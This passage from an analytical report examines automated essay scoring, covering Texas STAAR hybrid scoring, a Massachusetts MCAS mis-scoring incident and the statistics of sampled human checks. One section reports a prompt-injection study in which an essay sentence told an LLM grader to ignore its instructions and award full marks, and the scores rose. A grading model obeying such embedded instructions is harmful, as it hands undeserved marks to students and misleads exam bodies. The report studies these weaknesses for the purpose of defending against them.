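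Blind human reading of every essay, as on the GRE, avoids this problem because a person reads even the strange essays. Programmes that want fewer human readings have to rely on flags. Older filters looked for unusual length or off-topic vocabulary, and state tests use condition codes to label answers that should not get an ordinary score, such as blank or off-topic ones. ETS later built a warning flag for BABEL essays. Singla and colleagues considered the older filters brittle and built two of their own.

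Their first detector used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how predictable each essay's wording was. In their reported results for three questions, it caught every BABEL essay and at least 98% of shuffled ones, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal essays. Checking the flagged essays would take people little time. If one essay in 1,000 were nonsense, they would read fewer than ten normal essays for each nonsense essay they caught.

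The second detector looked for trigger words and was much less practical than its average accuracy of 94% suggests. On one question it caught 99% of the tampered essays, and 84% of the essays it flagged were tampered with. But half the essays in that test contained triggers, which implies that the detector flagged about 19% of the normal essays. If only one essay in 1,000 were tampered with, people would have to read roughly 190 normal essays to find it.

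Singla and colleagues also asked three language-testing experts and 20 potential test takers to try to fool an engine that a major testing company was using. The detectors caught 92% of attempts that used nonsense, repetition or trigger words, but only 52% of those that used bad grammar or repeated part of the question. The second group is hard to detect because honest candidates who write poorly also make grammatical errors, and many good writers open by restating the question.

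### What newer engines fixed

The best recent evidence that an engine can match human raters comes from a French-language certification test. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained eight designs based on CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, on 27,683 essays, each assigned one of six levels from beginner to near-native.

On those essays, the human raters seemed far better than the engines. They matched the official level 75% of the time, and the best engine did so 60% of the time. But the raters' own scores had helped to set the official level. The researchers therefore used a second set of 961 essays, each scored by between 9 and 55 people, so that no one rater had much influence on the standard:

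| Compared with the consensus of 9 to 55 raters | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| First human rater | 59% | 0.88 |
| Second human rater | 65% | 0.89 |
| Best single engine | 67% | 0.92 |

The ranking reversed when the standard improved. This supports Perelman's point that how the human standard is built can decide the result, although here the better standard favoured the engine. It is also much stronger evidence than ASAP provided, because the engine and the individual raters were measured against the same standard.

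The old validity problems remained. Wilkens and colleagues found signs that the engine relied heavily on spelling and other word-level errors. It placed some writers at the lowest level, while human raters, who considered fluency and sentence structure, placed them two levels higher. One candidate had typed "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A native speaker could read the essay easily, but the engine could not handle the misspellings. The engine also cannot detect off-topic answers, which is one reason the testing body, France Éducation international, uses it alongside human raters.

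General-purpose language models should do better on content, and they avoid one cause of overstability because they aren't trained to predict the scores of ordinary essays. Current models probably no longer give high marks to shuffled sentences or BABEL prose, but the recent studies discussed here did not repeat those tests.

No More Marking, a British company that uses language models to judge schoolchildren's writing, has looked for new tricks that fool the models and found none. Its judges, human and AI, see two pieces of writing and pick the better one. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon) reports that two humans make the same choice about 85% of the time, and an AI and a human do so 82% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Daisy Christodoulou, the company's education director, reviews the largest disagreements and finds that most come from people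 pressing the wrong button or being misled by poor handwriting.

The company infers from this that its AI judges reward the same qualities as people do. It also notes that the AI's scores rise with children's age and are consistent from one session to the next. But older children tend to write more, and a child who writes a lot in one session will probably write a lot in the next, so a judge that rewarded length could pass all of these checks. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that a measure of length alone would be highly reproducible, and they have not yet run the adversarial tests they plan.

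### A new way to cheat

Unlike older engines, language models can follow instructions in an essay. A student can exploit this by addressing the grader directly, a technique called *prompt injection*.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to each of 100 essays by Estonian ninth-graders, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and award full marks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with no protection against the attack, raised its scores by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Newer models or a more careful prompt may resist the attack better, but it requires no skill or knowledge of the model.

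The same study compared five language models with human raters on 1,545 trial-exam essays. The models scored nine criteria separately, without any marked examples. In grade 9, the best model missed the average of two human scores by 2.7 points out of 27. Results were worse in grade 12, where GPT-4.1 scored essays 4.7 points too high on average, and a stricter prompt only reduced the excess to 4.3.

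Karjus and colleagues' own figures show that the models' total scores often fell outside the range of human scores, although the paper concludes that they always stayed within it. The range for each essay was generous, running from the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones. The models' totals fell inside it for 46% to 68% of grade 9 essays and 36% to 55% of grade 12 essays.

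Estonia's human scoring has problems too. Two people read each final-year exam essay blind. In 2024, their scores differed enough to need a third reader on 8.5% of 7,672 essays. Of 96 students who appealed, 60% got a higher score.

The researchers propose that experts first score a set of essays, which the exam board would use to choose the best software for each criterion. In their study, tools built for spelling and punctuation beat the language models on those criteria. For live scoring, they offer two options. In the first, a human rater and the machine both score every essay, and large disagreements go to a moderator. In the second, the machine scores everything first so that people can concentrate on borderline essays, disagreements and anomalies such as prompt injection.

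The first option is much safer against gaming, provided the human scores the essay before seeing the machine's score. With the second, a successful injection may produce a confident high mark that is neither borderline nor disputed, so nobody would read the essay unless a separate filter caught it. According to Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, AI must not be the only thing that determines a student's mark in England. Either option could satisfy that rule.

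No More Marking has a cheaper arrangement, in which people make 10% of the comparisons, enough for two human judgments of every piece of writing. When a reader asked about prompt injection, No More Marking replied that those people could flag it. They would have to flag it explicitly, because two human judgments per piece implies about 20 comparisons in total, and if both people only preferred the other essay, the AI's 18 votes would still outweigh theirs.

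## Texas: which answers a human reads

On the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), an engine gives most written answers their final score, and no person reads them. The tests changed in 2023 to include an essay on every reading test. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the state education agency estimated that scoring the new format by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In December 2023 the agency introduced a system it calls hybrid scoring, in which an engine scores every answer and people read about a quarter of them. Texas had about 15,000 human scorers in 2023 and hired almost 10,000 fewer the next year, The Austin Chronicle reported in May 2026.

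The fullest account of the design covers spring 2024, when students wrote 9.69 million answers on the reading and writing tests for grades 3 to 8 and two high school English courses. According to the Texas Education Agency's technical report on those tests, 28.2% of the answers received their final score from a human. Cambium Assessment built the scoring engine and also evaluated it. Pearson supplied the human scores.

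Each test had two short-answer questions and an essay. One short-answer question, worth one point, asked students to rewrite a sentence or two correctly. The other, worth two points, tested their understanding of a passage. Two raters each gave the essay up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions, such as grammar and spelling. The reported score was the sum of their points, so the maximum was 10.

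### Three routes to a human reader

After the engine has scored an answer, the answer can reach a person in three ways:

- It falls into a random sample of about 10%, which the agency uses to monitor the engine and the human raters.
- It gets a condition code that marks it as unusual, for instance because it is full of words that the engine did not meet in training, or because the engine's two internal models gave the essay very different scores.
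- The engine's confidence in its own score is below the 10th percentile.

The raters work blind, and their scores replace the engine's. One person reads each short answer, and a second person reads about a quarter of them as a check. If the two disagree, an expert decides. Two people read every essay in the random and low-confidence groups. If their scores differ by more than a point on ideas or conventions, an expert's score replaces both. Answers with condition codes go straight to experts.

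| What happened to the answer | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human score, random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Human score, condition code | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Human score, low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Automatic zero, no human reading | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Engine's score, no human reading | 70.4% | 60.8% |

The confidence figure comes from a separate statistical model. Cambium took answers that people had already scored and recorded whether the engine's score matched the human one. It then fitted a regression that predicts a match from the pattern of the engine's outputs. If the engine rates a 1 and a 2 as almost equally likely, for example, a match is less likely. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a public guide to the system, notes that low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores.

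A 10th-percentile cut-off should send about 10% of answers to people. The actual share was over 16% because Cambium retrained the engine partway through, and a person read any answer for which either the old or the new version had low confidence.

### Zeros without a human reading

Six of the nine condition codes give an answer zero without sending it to a person. They cover:

- blank answers
- refusals such as "I don't know", and answers with no letters or numbers
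- answers longer than 30 characters that are mainly in Spanish
- answers below a minimum length, which for essays is nine words
- answers that mostly repeat the same text over and over
- essays in which 80% of the text matches the passage, the question or the directions

In spring 2024 these rules gave zeros to about 10% of all essays, or roughly 320,000, and to nearly 16% of third-grade essays. Blank responses don't need a trained rater, but the copying rule, which applied to 3.9% of essays (about 126,000), is harder to defend without a human check. Human raters have a similar code for answers with no original writing, but the engine's rule can apply even when a fifth of the essay is the student's own work. Raters might have given many of those essays a zero anyway, since the scoring rubric allows a zero for a genuine attempt. The agency chose the thresholds using data from spring 2023,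 but its spring 2024 results include no human scores for these essays.

The random sample does not include any automatic zeros, because the agency removes them before drawing it. The sample's size is consistent with this, since it contains 9.0% of all essays, a tenth of the 90% that did not get an automatic zero. However, the 2023 guide says that answers with condition codes go to trained human scorers, and it mentions no exceptions.

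Some of the answers people read hardly needed human review. Experts gave zeros to between 97% and 100% of the answers flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, depending on the question, and the agency has suggested it might stop sending those answers to people. Reviewing essays flagged for odd scores was a much better use of experts' time. In grade 6, experts gave 48% of those essays a zero for ideas and gave 7% full marks.

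### How well the engine matched human raters

The agency compared the engine's scores with final human scores, and human raters' scores with each other. These are the averages for the 16 short-answer questions:

| | Exact agreement: two humans | Exact agreement: engine and human | QWK: two humans | QWK: engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

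As in the 2012 competition, the engine had a slightly easier target because an expert had corrected some of the final human scores. The advantage is small here, since only about a quarter of the short answers had a second reading and the raters disagreed on about 15% of those. Experts could therefore have changed at most 4% of the scores.

The low-confidence answers were harder to score than the random sample, for humans and especially for the engine. Agreement between two humans was 6 points lower on these answers, while the engine's agreement with humans was 15 points lower. Human readers changed the engine's score on 27.5% of low-confidence answers, about twice the 12.9% rate in the random sample. Some of those changes were improvements, but others replaced the engine's score with one person's view of a borderline answer. Two human readers disagreed with each other on 21% of the low-confidence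 answers.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how often human raters would have agreed with the scores nobody checked. If low-confidence answers were as common in the random sample as elsewhere, they made up about 19% of it. The overall agreement of 87.1% then implies that the engine matched human raters on about 90% of the other short answers. About 4.5 million short answers kept the engine's score, so a human rater would have scored more than 400,000 of them differently. Having people read them all would not have eliminated disagreement, since by the same calculation two people would have disagreed on about 14% of them. But by this estimate, around 60% of the disagreements between the engine and human raters were on answers that the engine scored with higher confidence.

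Exact agreement was lower on essays, whose scores have more possible values. Depending on the grade, the engine matched the human total for ideas on 49% to 59% of essays in the random sample and differed by two or more points out of six on 7% to 13%. QWK was 0.86 to 0.92 for ideas and 0.81 to 0.88 for conventions, well above the usual 0.70 threshold. On low-confidence essays, the engine matched the human total for ideas only 33% to 50% of the time, and in grade 6 it differed by two or more points on 29% of them.

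The agency would have needed four human readings of each essay to compare those totals with human disagreement, so it looked at single raters' scores instead. The engine contains two models for each part of the essay score, one trained to predict the first rater's score and the other the second rater's. Averaged over all grades and both parts of the score, two people gave the same score 66.5% of the time. The first model matched its rater equally often, and the second matched its rater 70.6% of the time. This comparison is fairer than the one for short answers because each model was trained to predict one person's scores.

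Many students got zeros on their essays in December 2023, when Texas first used the engine, and critics blamed the engine. Agency officials pointed to other causes, including the large number of students retaking the test. In the spring 2024 random sample, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than human raters did in every grade, averaging about 25% compared with 29%. These figures are evidence against the idea that the engine is generally more likely than people to give a zero, but they don't settle what happened in December, because they exclude automatic zeros and come from different tests.

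The agency compared the engine's scores with human scores for boys, girls, Black, Latino and white students, students from low-income families, and students still learning English. The average engine and human scores differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations for any group on any type of question. On one tenth-grade question, the engine's scoring missed the agency's standard for exact agreement among boys and English learners. Two human raters agreed on 83.6% of the English learners' answers to that question, while the engine and human raters agreed on 77.8%.

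These gaps are much smaller than the 0.60 that ETS found for GRE test takers in China. However, the Texas groups are broad, and an average over thousands of students could hide a problem with essays from one coaching programme or district. The comparison also leaves out automatic zeros, which the agency reports by question but not by student group. This omission matters most for English learners, who are probably more likely than other students to write a very short answer or switch to Spanish. People score all answers on the Spanish versions that the state offers for some tests.

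### A sample that both tested and trained the engine

Cambium first trained the engine on answers from field tests, using 2022 field tests for the essays. During live testing, from 7 to 19 April 2024, the agency received four monitoring reports a day. They covered the share of answers taking each route to a human reader, and the engine's agreement with humans on the random sample, on each type of routed answer, and on low-confidence answers. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that if an engine does not match human scoring well enough, it pauses scoring, has the engine reprogrammed and rescores the affected answers.

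Cambium also retrained every model on answers from the live test, regardless of how well the old version was doing, to fit the engine to how students were writing and raters were scoring that spring. It used the part of the random sample for which human scores had already come back, then rescored all 9.69 million answers. The agency calls this retraining "in-window", although one passage of its technical report dates it to a few days after testing closed.

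The retraining data included 28.8% of the short answers in the random sample and 17.4% of the essays. The headline agreement figures cover the whole sample, including these answers. An engine usually does better on its training data than on new answers, so the 87.1% agreement for short answers is somewhat too high.

The published figures put a limit on the damage. Cambium used about 85% of the retraining data to fit the engine and kept the rest for evaluation, so the engine had learned from about 24.5% of the short answers in the random sample. Suppose it matched the human score on every one of those. Its agreement on the others would then be

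$$\frac{87.1 - 24.5}{100 - 24.5} \approx 83\%$$

This worst case is two points below the agreement between two humans and still within the agency's standard. The true figure must be higher, because so many training answers were borderline that the engine cannot have matched them all.

The agency also reports agreement on the 15% of answers that Cambium kept for evaluation, which the engine had not seen before. The engine matched human scores on 87.8% of the short answers. But according to a footnote, the retraining data consisted mainly of answers on which two human raters had agreed, probably because disputed answers were still waiting for an expert. Such answers tend to be easier for an engine to score too. The agency realised that this made human agreement look too high, so for short answers it took the human figure from the full random sample. It did not adjust the engine's figure, so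 the comparison is between the engine's performance on mostly easy answers and human performance on all kinds. Even with this advantage, the engine missed the standard on the tenth-grade question that had caused trouble for English learners. Across all students, it agreed with a human on 77.0% of answers to that question, while two humans agreed on 84.1%.

Cambium fitted the confidence model to the same mostly undisputed answers, so it had few examples of the borderline cases it was meant to flag. It still seems to have worked, since human raters disagreed more often on the answers it flagged. A model fitted to a representative share of disputed answers might have flagged more borderline cases.

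The agency could have run a cleaner audit with the data it already had. More than 70% of the short answers and more than 80% of the essays in the random sample were not used in the retraining. Measuring agreement on those answers alone would have tested the final engine on answers it had not been trained on. Disputed answers would have been slightly overrepresented, since the retraining used mostly undisputed ones, but any bias would have lowered the engine's measured agreement. The agency's plans include getting human scores back faster and possibly enlarging the random sample, which would make it easier to keep some answers out of retraining.

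### What the appeals show

Parents and school districts can ask the state to rescore a written answer. A person rescores it, and the score can rise but cannot fall. Requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026, according to the Texas Tribune article *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the increase to superintendents talking to one another and to press coverage.

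| | Submitted for rescoring | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 answers | about 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Texas, 2025 | about 21,600 tests | 28% by late July |
| Texas, spring 2026 | 64,489 requests | about 21% |

The Dallas count for 2024 is larger than the Tribune's count for the whole state, so the two must measure different things.

Some scores would rise on appeal even if the engine were perfect, so the right-hand column does not measure the engine's error rate. In the spring 2024 random sample, two human raters gave different scores to about 24% of two-point answers. If the state had taken a random batch of two-point answers scored by one person and sent them to a second, the new score would have been higher about 12% of the time. Rescoring also cannot reveal scores that were too high, because districts have no reason to appeal them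 and the state would not lower them. Tricia Cave of ATPE, a Texas educators' association, came close to treating the results as an error rate in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* (Cave, 2025), where she cited Dallas officials' view that they cast serious doubt on the system's reliability.

Districts select the answers they send for rescoring. The state charges them $50 for each request that does not lead to a higher score, under the rules in the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, so they have good reason to pick answers that look underscored. An agency official made this point in a letter to Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, where rescoring had raised about 37% of a sample of 79 tests. Statewide, the share of requests that led to a higher score fell from 28% to about 21% as requests tripled, which is what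 one would expect if districts had started with their strongest cases and then moved on to weaker ones.

Of the more than 13,300 reading scores that Texas raised in 2026, human raters had originally given 42% and the engine 58%. If people scored about 28% of answers that year, as in 2024, a human score was nearly twice as likely as an engine score to be raised. The routing rules send human raters the borderline answers, where a second reader is most likely to disagree, so this difference does not show that they score less accurately than the engine. A fair comparison would require the number of appeals against each kind of score, preferably for answers of similar difficulty.

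A much larger correction came in September 2026, when about 27,200 students gained credit after content experts reviewed "text entry" answers, in which students type a number, a word or a phrase. The agency told the Tribune that its scoring engine had graded none of these answers (*11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, Menchaca, 2026).

Dallas's third-grade results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. In 2025 the district submitted about 450 third-grade tests. Scores rose on 85% of them, and nearly 40% rose by four or more points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. In the spring 2024 random sample, the engine's score differed from the human total by two or more points on only about 7% of third-grade essays, for ideas and for conventions alike, so four-point gaps should be rare. Something may have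 been wrong with the scoring of the 2025 third-grade essay, or districts may have chosen third-grade tests more carefully than the rest. An audit of the 2025 engine could help decide between these explanations, but as of July 2026 the list of studies on the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page had no report on the automated scoring of STAAR reading tests after spring 2024.

### The dispute over what the appeals mean

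The agency tells its critics that judging writing always involves some variability, and that rescoring changes human scores as well as machine ones. It also stresses that few scores change. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a longer reprint of the Tribune's story, puts the figure at fewer than 0.5% of the written answers on the 2026 reading tests. This is no better an error rate than the 35% from Dallas, because it counts every answer that nobody appealed as correct. The random sample is a much better guide than either, and it suggests that a human rater would change the scores of about one in ten of the short answers that nobody reads.

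School districts also challenged the engine in court, as part of a wider lawsuit against the state education commissioner, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" He also quoted Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing expert who advises Texas and testified for the state. Ho had concluded that students' achievement had really declined and the scoring system was not to blame. Brister's point about rescoring is correct for a single answer but weaker for large groups of answers, where a pattern like the third-grade one can reveal a fault even if nobody can prove which score each essay deserved.

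Some of the critics' arguments would hold even if the engine scored as well as people. Rinehart objected that Texas uses the scores to give schools grades from A to F without allowing for error. After rescoring, 38 schools in Arlington got higher scores, and some went from an F to a D. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, the district appealed 59 students' tests, and seven of those students went from failing their English test to passing it. David DeMatthews, who studies educational leadership at the University of Texas, did not regard the appeals as decisive evidence against the engine, but he worried that people would stop checking it over time.

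Texas AFT, a teachers' union, warned that schools might teach students formulaic writing that suits the engine. Agreement figures cannot rule this out, for the reasons given in the previous section. Schools had also had little time to adapt by the spring 2024 tests, which came only months after Texas began using the engine.

The appeal system also has a fairness problem. Because scores can only rise, a district that appeals more will tend to get better results, even if its original scores were as accurate as everyone else's. Dallas could afford to appeal, though at $50 for each of the roughly 3,500 tests that did not improve in 2025, its bill would have been about $176,000. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson, thought that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on an appeal.

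Texas now does some of these second readings automatically. Since December 2025, it has rescored the essay of any student whose reading test total is within one point of the next performance level, according to a Texas Education Agency (2026) bulletin to districts. This helps students whose districts would not have paid for an appeal, and it puts the extra readings where one point matters most. But it may not make pass/fail decisions much more accurate. In Hill's Pennsylvania data, extra readings near the pass mark hardly changed how often two teams of raters agreed on who had passed. The Texas rule also covers students just below a level but not those just above it, so if scores cannot fall in automatic rescoring either, it will push results upward.

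For the December 2025 tests, the agency sent districts a comparison of the original and new scores for these essays. Because the essays were selected by a fixed rule, the share whose scores changed would be easier to interpret than the results of appeals.

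## Massachusetts: an error that a ten percent check did not report

In Massachusetts, as in Texas, an engine alone scores most younger students' essays. In 2025 the engine mis-scored about 1,400 of them. People were also reading 10% of the essays as a check, but the error was discovered because a teacher thought some scores looked wrong.

The essays are part of the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's annual tests. The state education department, Massachusetts DESE, counted 471,304 students who took at least one MCAS test in spring 2025. The department began considering automated scoring in 2018. Riley (2018), in *Preliminary Information on Automated Test Scoring*, gave faster results as the main reason and lower costs as a later benefit. In a first trial, an engine rescored one essay question from 2017 and agreed closely with expert human scorers. A second trial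 covered nearly 400,000 answers from 2018, according to a memo to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019).

Both trials took place after the state had reported the students' results. They tested how well the engine judged essays but could not test live scoring, where the 2025 fault probably arose.

### The error and its discovery

The 2025 review rule, described in the first section, required read-behind on 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8 and a human score alongside the engine's for every grade 10 essay. The department also sends districts preliminary results each year and gives them a "discrepancy period" to report problems.

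In mid-July, during that period, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not match the essays and told the principal and district leaders. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, then reread three essays. She thought two of the scores were off, one by one point and the other by two, which could be ordinary disagreement between raters. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

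After the department learned of the error, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department said the problem was resolved in early August, before families would normally receive their reports. It confirmed the error publicly in September, after the television station NBC10 reported it, and said the error had affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts.

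Boston.com also gives an average of one or two affected students per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten each. Perhaps a typical district had one or two and a few had many more.

The department described the cause only as a "technical issue". A newsletter from ClassCloud, an education AI company, says Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine had taken points off students who quoted the passage without quotation marks. That account is second-hand, and it is hard to reconcile with a temporary fault, since a scoring model that penalized missing quotation marks would do so in every essay. It is also unclear which grades the fault affected, how large most of the errors were, and how Cognia identified 1,400 essays across the state after starting with three in Lowell.

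### What a random 10% would have contained

The department has not said how many of the 1,400 essays were in the 10% that people read. The unofficial estimates below come from the published totals and assume that the 10% was a random sample.

The errors made up 0.19% of all essays. A random 10% sample should have included about 140 of them, with well under a one-in-a-thousand chance of including fewer than 100. If the check was random, people almost certainly read many of the mis-scored essays.

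Reading a mis-scored essay is different from recognising a fault. A rater who scores blind gives a good essay a 6 and moves on, without knowing that the engine gave it a 0. Somebody then has to compare the two scores, and the usual statistics would barely register the problem. Suppose that all 1,400 scores were six points too low, the worst case that the Lowell essay suggests, and that essay scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

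| Statistic | Effect of the 1,400 errors |
|---|---|
| Statewide average score | Falls by 0.01 points |
| SMD | Moves by less than 0.01, against a usual limit of 0.15 |
| Exact agreement | Falls by at most 0.19 percentage points |
| QWK | Falls by about 0.015 |

The errors would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. In Texas, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human total by two or more points on at least 7% of essays. At that rate, a sample of 75,000 Massachusetts essays would contain more than 5,000 such gaps. A rule that flagged every gap of five points or more would isolate the worst cases, but someone would still have to investigate them together and notice their common cause.

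The department told Boston.com that it uses the human readings to compare scores and check for discrepancies. In its statement, the department did not say whether that comparison flagged any of the 1,400 essays or, if it did, what happened next.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having humans score 10% of essays might not be enough for high-stakes results. Doubling the sample would have raised the expected number of mis-scored essays it contained from 140 to 280. If 140 did not lead anyone to the fault, 280 might not have either. A bigger sample would help individual districts more. A district with two affected essays has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that neither is in a 10% sample. With ten affected essays, the chance that the sample misses them all is still 35%.

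### Which ten percent?

The sample may not have been random. Rhode Island uses the Massachusetts tests under the name RICAS, and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* explains that the two states' answers went into a single pool for scoring. Measurement Incorporated ran the scoring engine, a modern version of Page's Project Essay Grade. Expert raters scored the 10% of essays on which the engine had the lowest confidence, and their scores counted. The other 90% kept the engine's scores.

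According to a footnote in the report, this design produced no paired human and machine scores, so Rhode Island could not calculate how well the two agreed during live scoring. Massachusetts's guide describes its 10% as a read-behind and does not mention confidence, so the two states may have used different rules despite the shared pool. If Massachusetts did use Rhode Island's rule, the estimate of 140 no longer holds. As in Texas, low confidence usually meant a borderline essay. A technical fault may cause an engine to give a good essay a 0 with high confidence, and then nobody reads the essay. The Texas Education Agency guards against this by sending human scorers a random sample of essays as well as the low-confidence ones.

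Rhode Island's rules also show how a good essay could get a zero without a human reading it. Essays that the engine flagged as copied, off-topic or not in English went to an expert. But if the processing system found an empty essay field, it automatically labelled the answer blank. A good essay could therefore be labelled blank if a fault lost the student's text on the way to the engine. This would fit the Lowell zero but not the other two essays, and neither state has linked the error to this rule.

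The engine had already passed its tests. Rhode Island's report lists QWK values from 0.79 to 0.94 on validation sets of about 280 to 310 essays per question. These sets came from earlier field tests, so a fault that arose only in live scoring would not have appeared in them.

Massachusetts DESE updated its scoring guide on 26 September 2025, after the incident became public, and the guide still gives a 10% check rate for grades 3 to 8. The tests will change in 2027. Students in grades 3 to 5 will write two shorter "extended responses", worth five points each, in place of essays. Those in grades 6 to 8 will write one essay and one extended response instead of two essays, and grade 10 will keep two essays. Massachusetts DESE's *MCAS 2027 Grades 3–8 ELA Test Design Changes* (2026), a webinar for schools, presents shorter testing time as a main goal and does not cover how the department will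 score the new questions. If the department uses the same kind of engine, it will need to train the engine on human-scored answers to the new questions, and it will not yet have a record of how the engine performs on them in live scoring.

### What sampling can guarantee

Random sampling does come with a guarantee. If a share $p$ of essays contains an error and people read $n$ essays chosen at random, the chance that they read at least one of the errors is

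$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the Massachusetts error rate of 0.19%, this gives:

| Essays read | Chance of including at least one error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 17% |
| 290 | 42% |
| 1,600 | 95% |
| 75,000 | Almost 100% |

The formula also works in reverse. If people read $n$ random essays and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about $3/n$. If they found none in 75,000 essays, they could be 95% confident that there were fewer than about 30 errors in the whole state. This holds only if the readers, or whoever compares the scores, would recognise every error in the sample.

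With a fixed 10% sample, the chance of including at least one affected essay depends on how many essays the fault affects. The chance is 41% if the fault affects five essays in one school, and it reaches 95% at 29 essays.

Because a random sample corrects so few errors, Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, proposed using one sample to correct scores and another to estimate accuracy. They worked with a spoken-language exam in which each candidate answered six questions and received an overall level, and they compared three ways to choose answers for human scoring:

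- *Random sampling* gives every answer the same chance.
- *Uncertainty sampling* favours answers with machine scores that have often been wrong in the past. If the machine's "low intermediate" scores are less reliable than its "advanced" ones, people check more of them.
- *Reward sampling* also considers whether a correction would change the candidate's overall result.

For reward sampling, the method calculates an expected reward for each answer $d$ to which the machine gave the score $m$:

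$$E_R(d)=\sum_{c} p(c\mid m)\times \text{reward}(d,c)$$

Here $p(c\mid m)$ is the probability, based on past data, that a human would give the score $c$ when the machine gives $m$. The reward is the size of the change in the candidate's overall score if $c$ replaced $m$. Answers with higher expected rewards are more likely to go to a person.

One of the scoring models, built on BERT, got 66% of candidates' overall levels right by itself. Human scoring raised the figure as follows:

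| Answers scored by people | Random | Uncertainty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| 20% | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| 40% | 78% | 80% | 88% |

Reward sampling at 20% did better than random sampling at 40%. Part of every gain is automatic because the researchers counted every human score as correct. Uncertainty sampling barely beat random sampling. That is a weak result for routing by confidence, although the method estimated only how reliable each score level was. Texas's confidence model uses the engine's output for each answer, so it should be able to do better.

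The answers chosen for correction include too many of the machine's likely mistakes to give a fair estimate of the system's accuracy, so Singla, Krishna and colleagues drew a second sample to estimate accuracy after the corrections. They reported the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so true accuracy should fall below the reported figure in only about 5% of runs. They found that a second sample of 200 was enough for stable estimates.

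That guarantee covers average accuracy and would not have protected the student in Lowell. With an error rate of 0.19%, a random sample of 200 has only a 31% chance of including an error, and one error would hardly change the average. Reward sampling could also miss such an error, because it relies on past data. It is meant to find outliers like a zero from a student whose other answers scored well. But if the engine's zeros have nearly always been right, $p(c\mid m)$ will be tiny for every higher score, and the method will give the essay a low priority even while a new fault is producing wrong zeros.

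### What the teacher knew

The Lowell teacher could see the essay and the engine's score together, and had presumably read that student's writing all year. The raters who checked the ten percent sample had neither advantage, because a rater in a scoring centre sees only an anonymous essay and a rubric.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault gives a zero to one essay in 1,000, regardless of quality. A struggling writer earns a genuine zero on one essay in five, and a strong writer on one in 10,000. The chance that the fault caused a given zero is then about 0.5% for the struggling writer and about 91% for the strong one. A teacher who knows the students therefore has good reason to suspect the strong writer's zero even before rereading the essay.

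Teachers also do not need to be especially vigilant for this to work across a whole state. If each of the 1,400 errors had a 0.2% chance of prompting a report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would have been 94%. One report can be enough when the errors share a technical cause, because the contractor can then search for the rest. But this requires a reporting channel like the discrepancy period, someone who takes the complaint seriously, and a person who knows the writer. There is rarely such a person when the graded work is AI output.

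Schools also need to see the essays. Rhode Island's preliminary reports show schools each student's answer to a released essay question along with its score. When the state keeps essays secret so that it can reuse the question, a teacher would see only the score.

This kind of check is not blind, and teachers and districts benefit from higher scores. Crocker-Roberge knew the essays were in dispute when she reread them, so her 6 is not an independent score, though only extraordinary leniency would turn a true 0 into a 6. Complaints, like appeals in Texas, are also unlikely to uncover scores that are too high.

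If a struggling writer finally produces a good essay and the engine wrongly gives it a zero, the score looks normal to a teacher who does not reread the essay. A random sample would be as likely to include that student's essay as anyone else's.

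## Tutoria: how often teachers change AI-written feedback

Teachers who use Tutoria, a Brazilian feedback platform, see all the AI-written feedback before their students do, so they have a chance to catch any mistake, including the rare ones that a 10% sample would miss. But they usually change nothing: Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, examined 1,349 feedback drafts that 117 teachers had reviewed and found that the teachers sent 77.8% to students unchanged.

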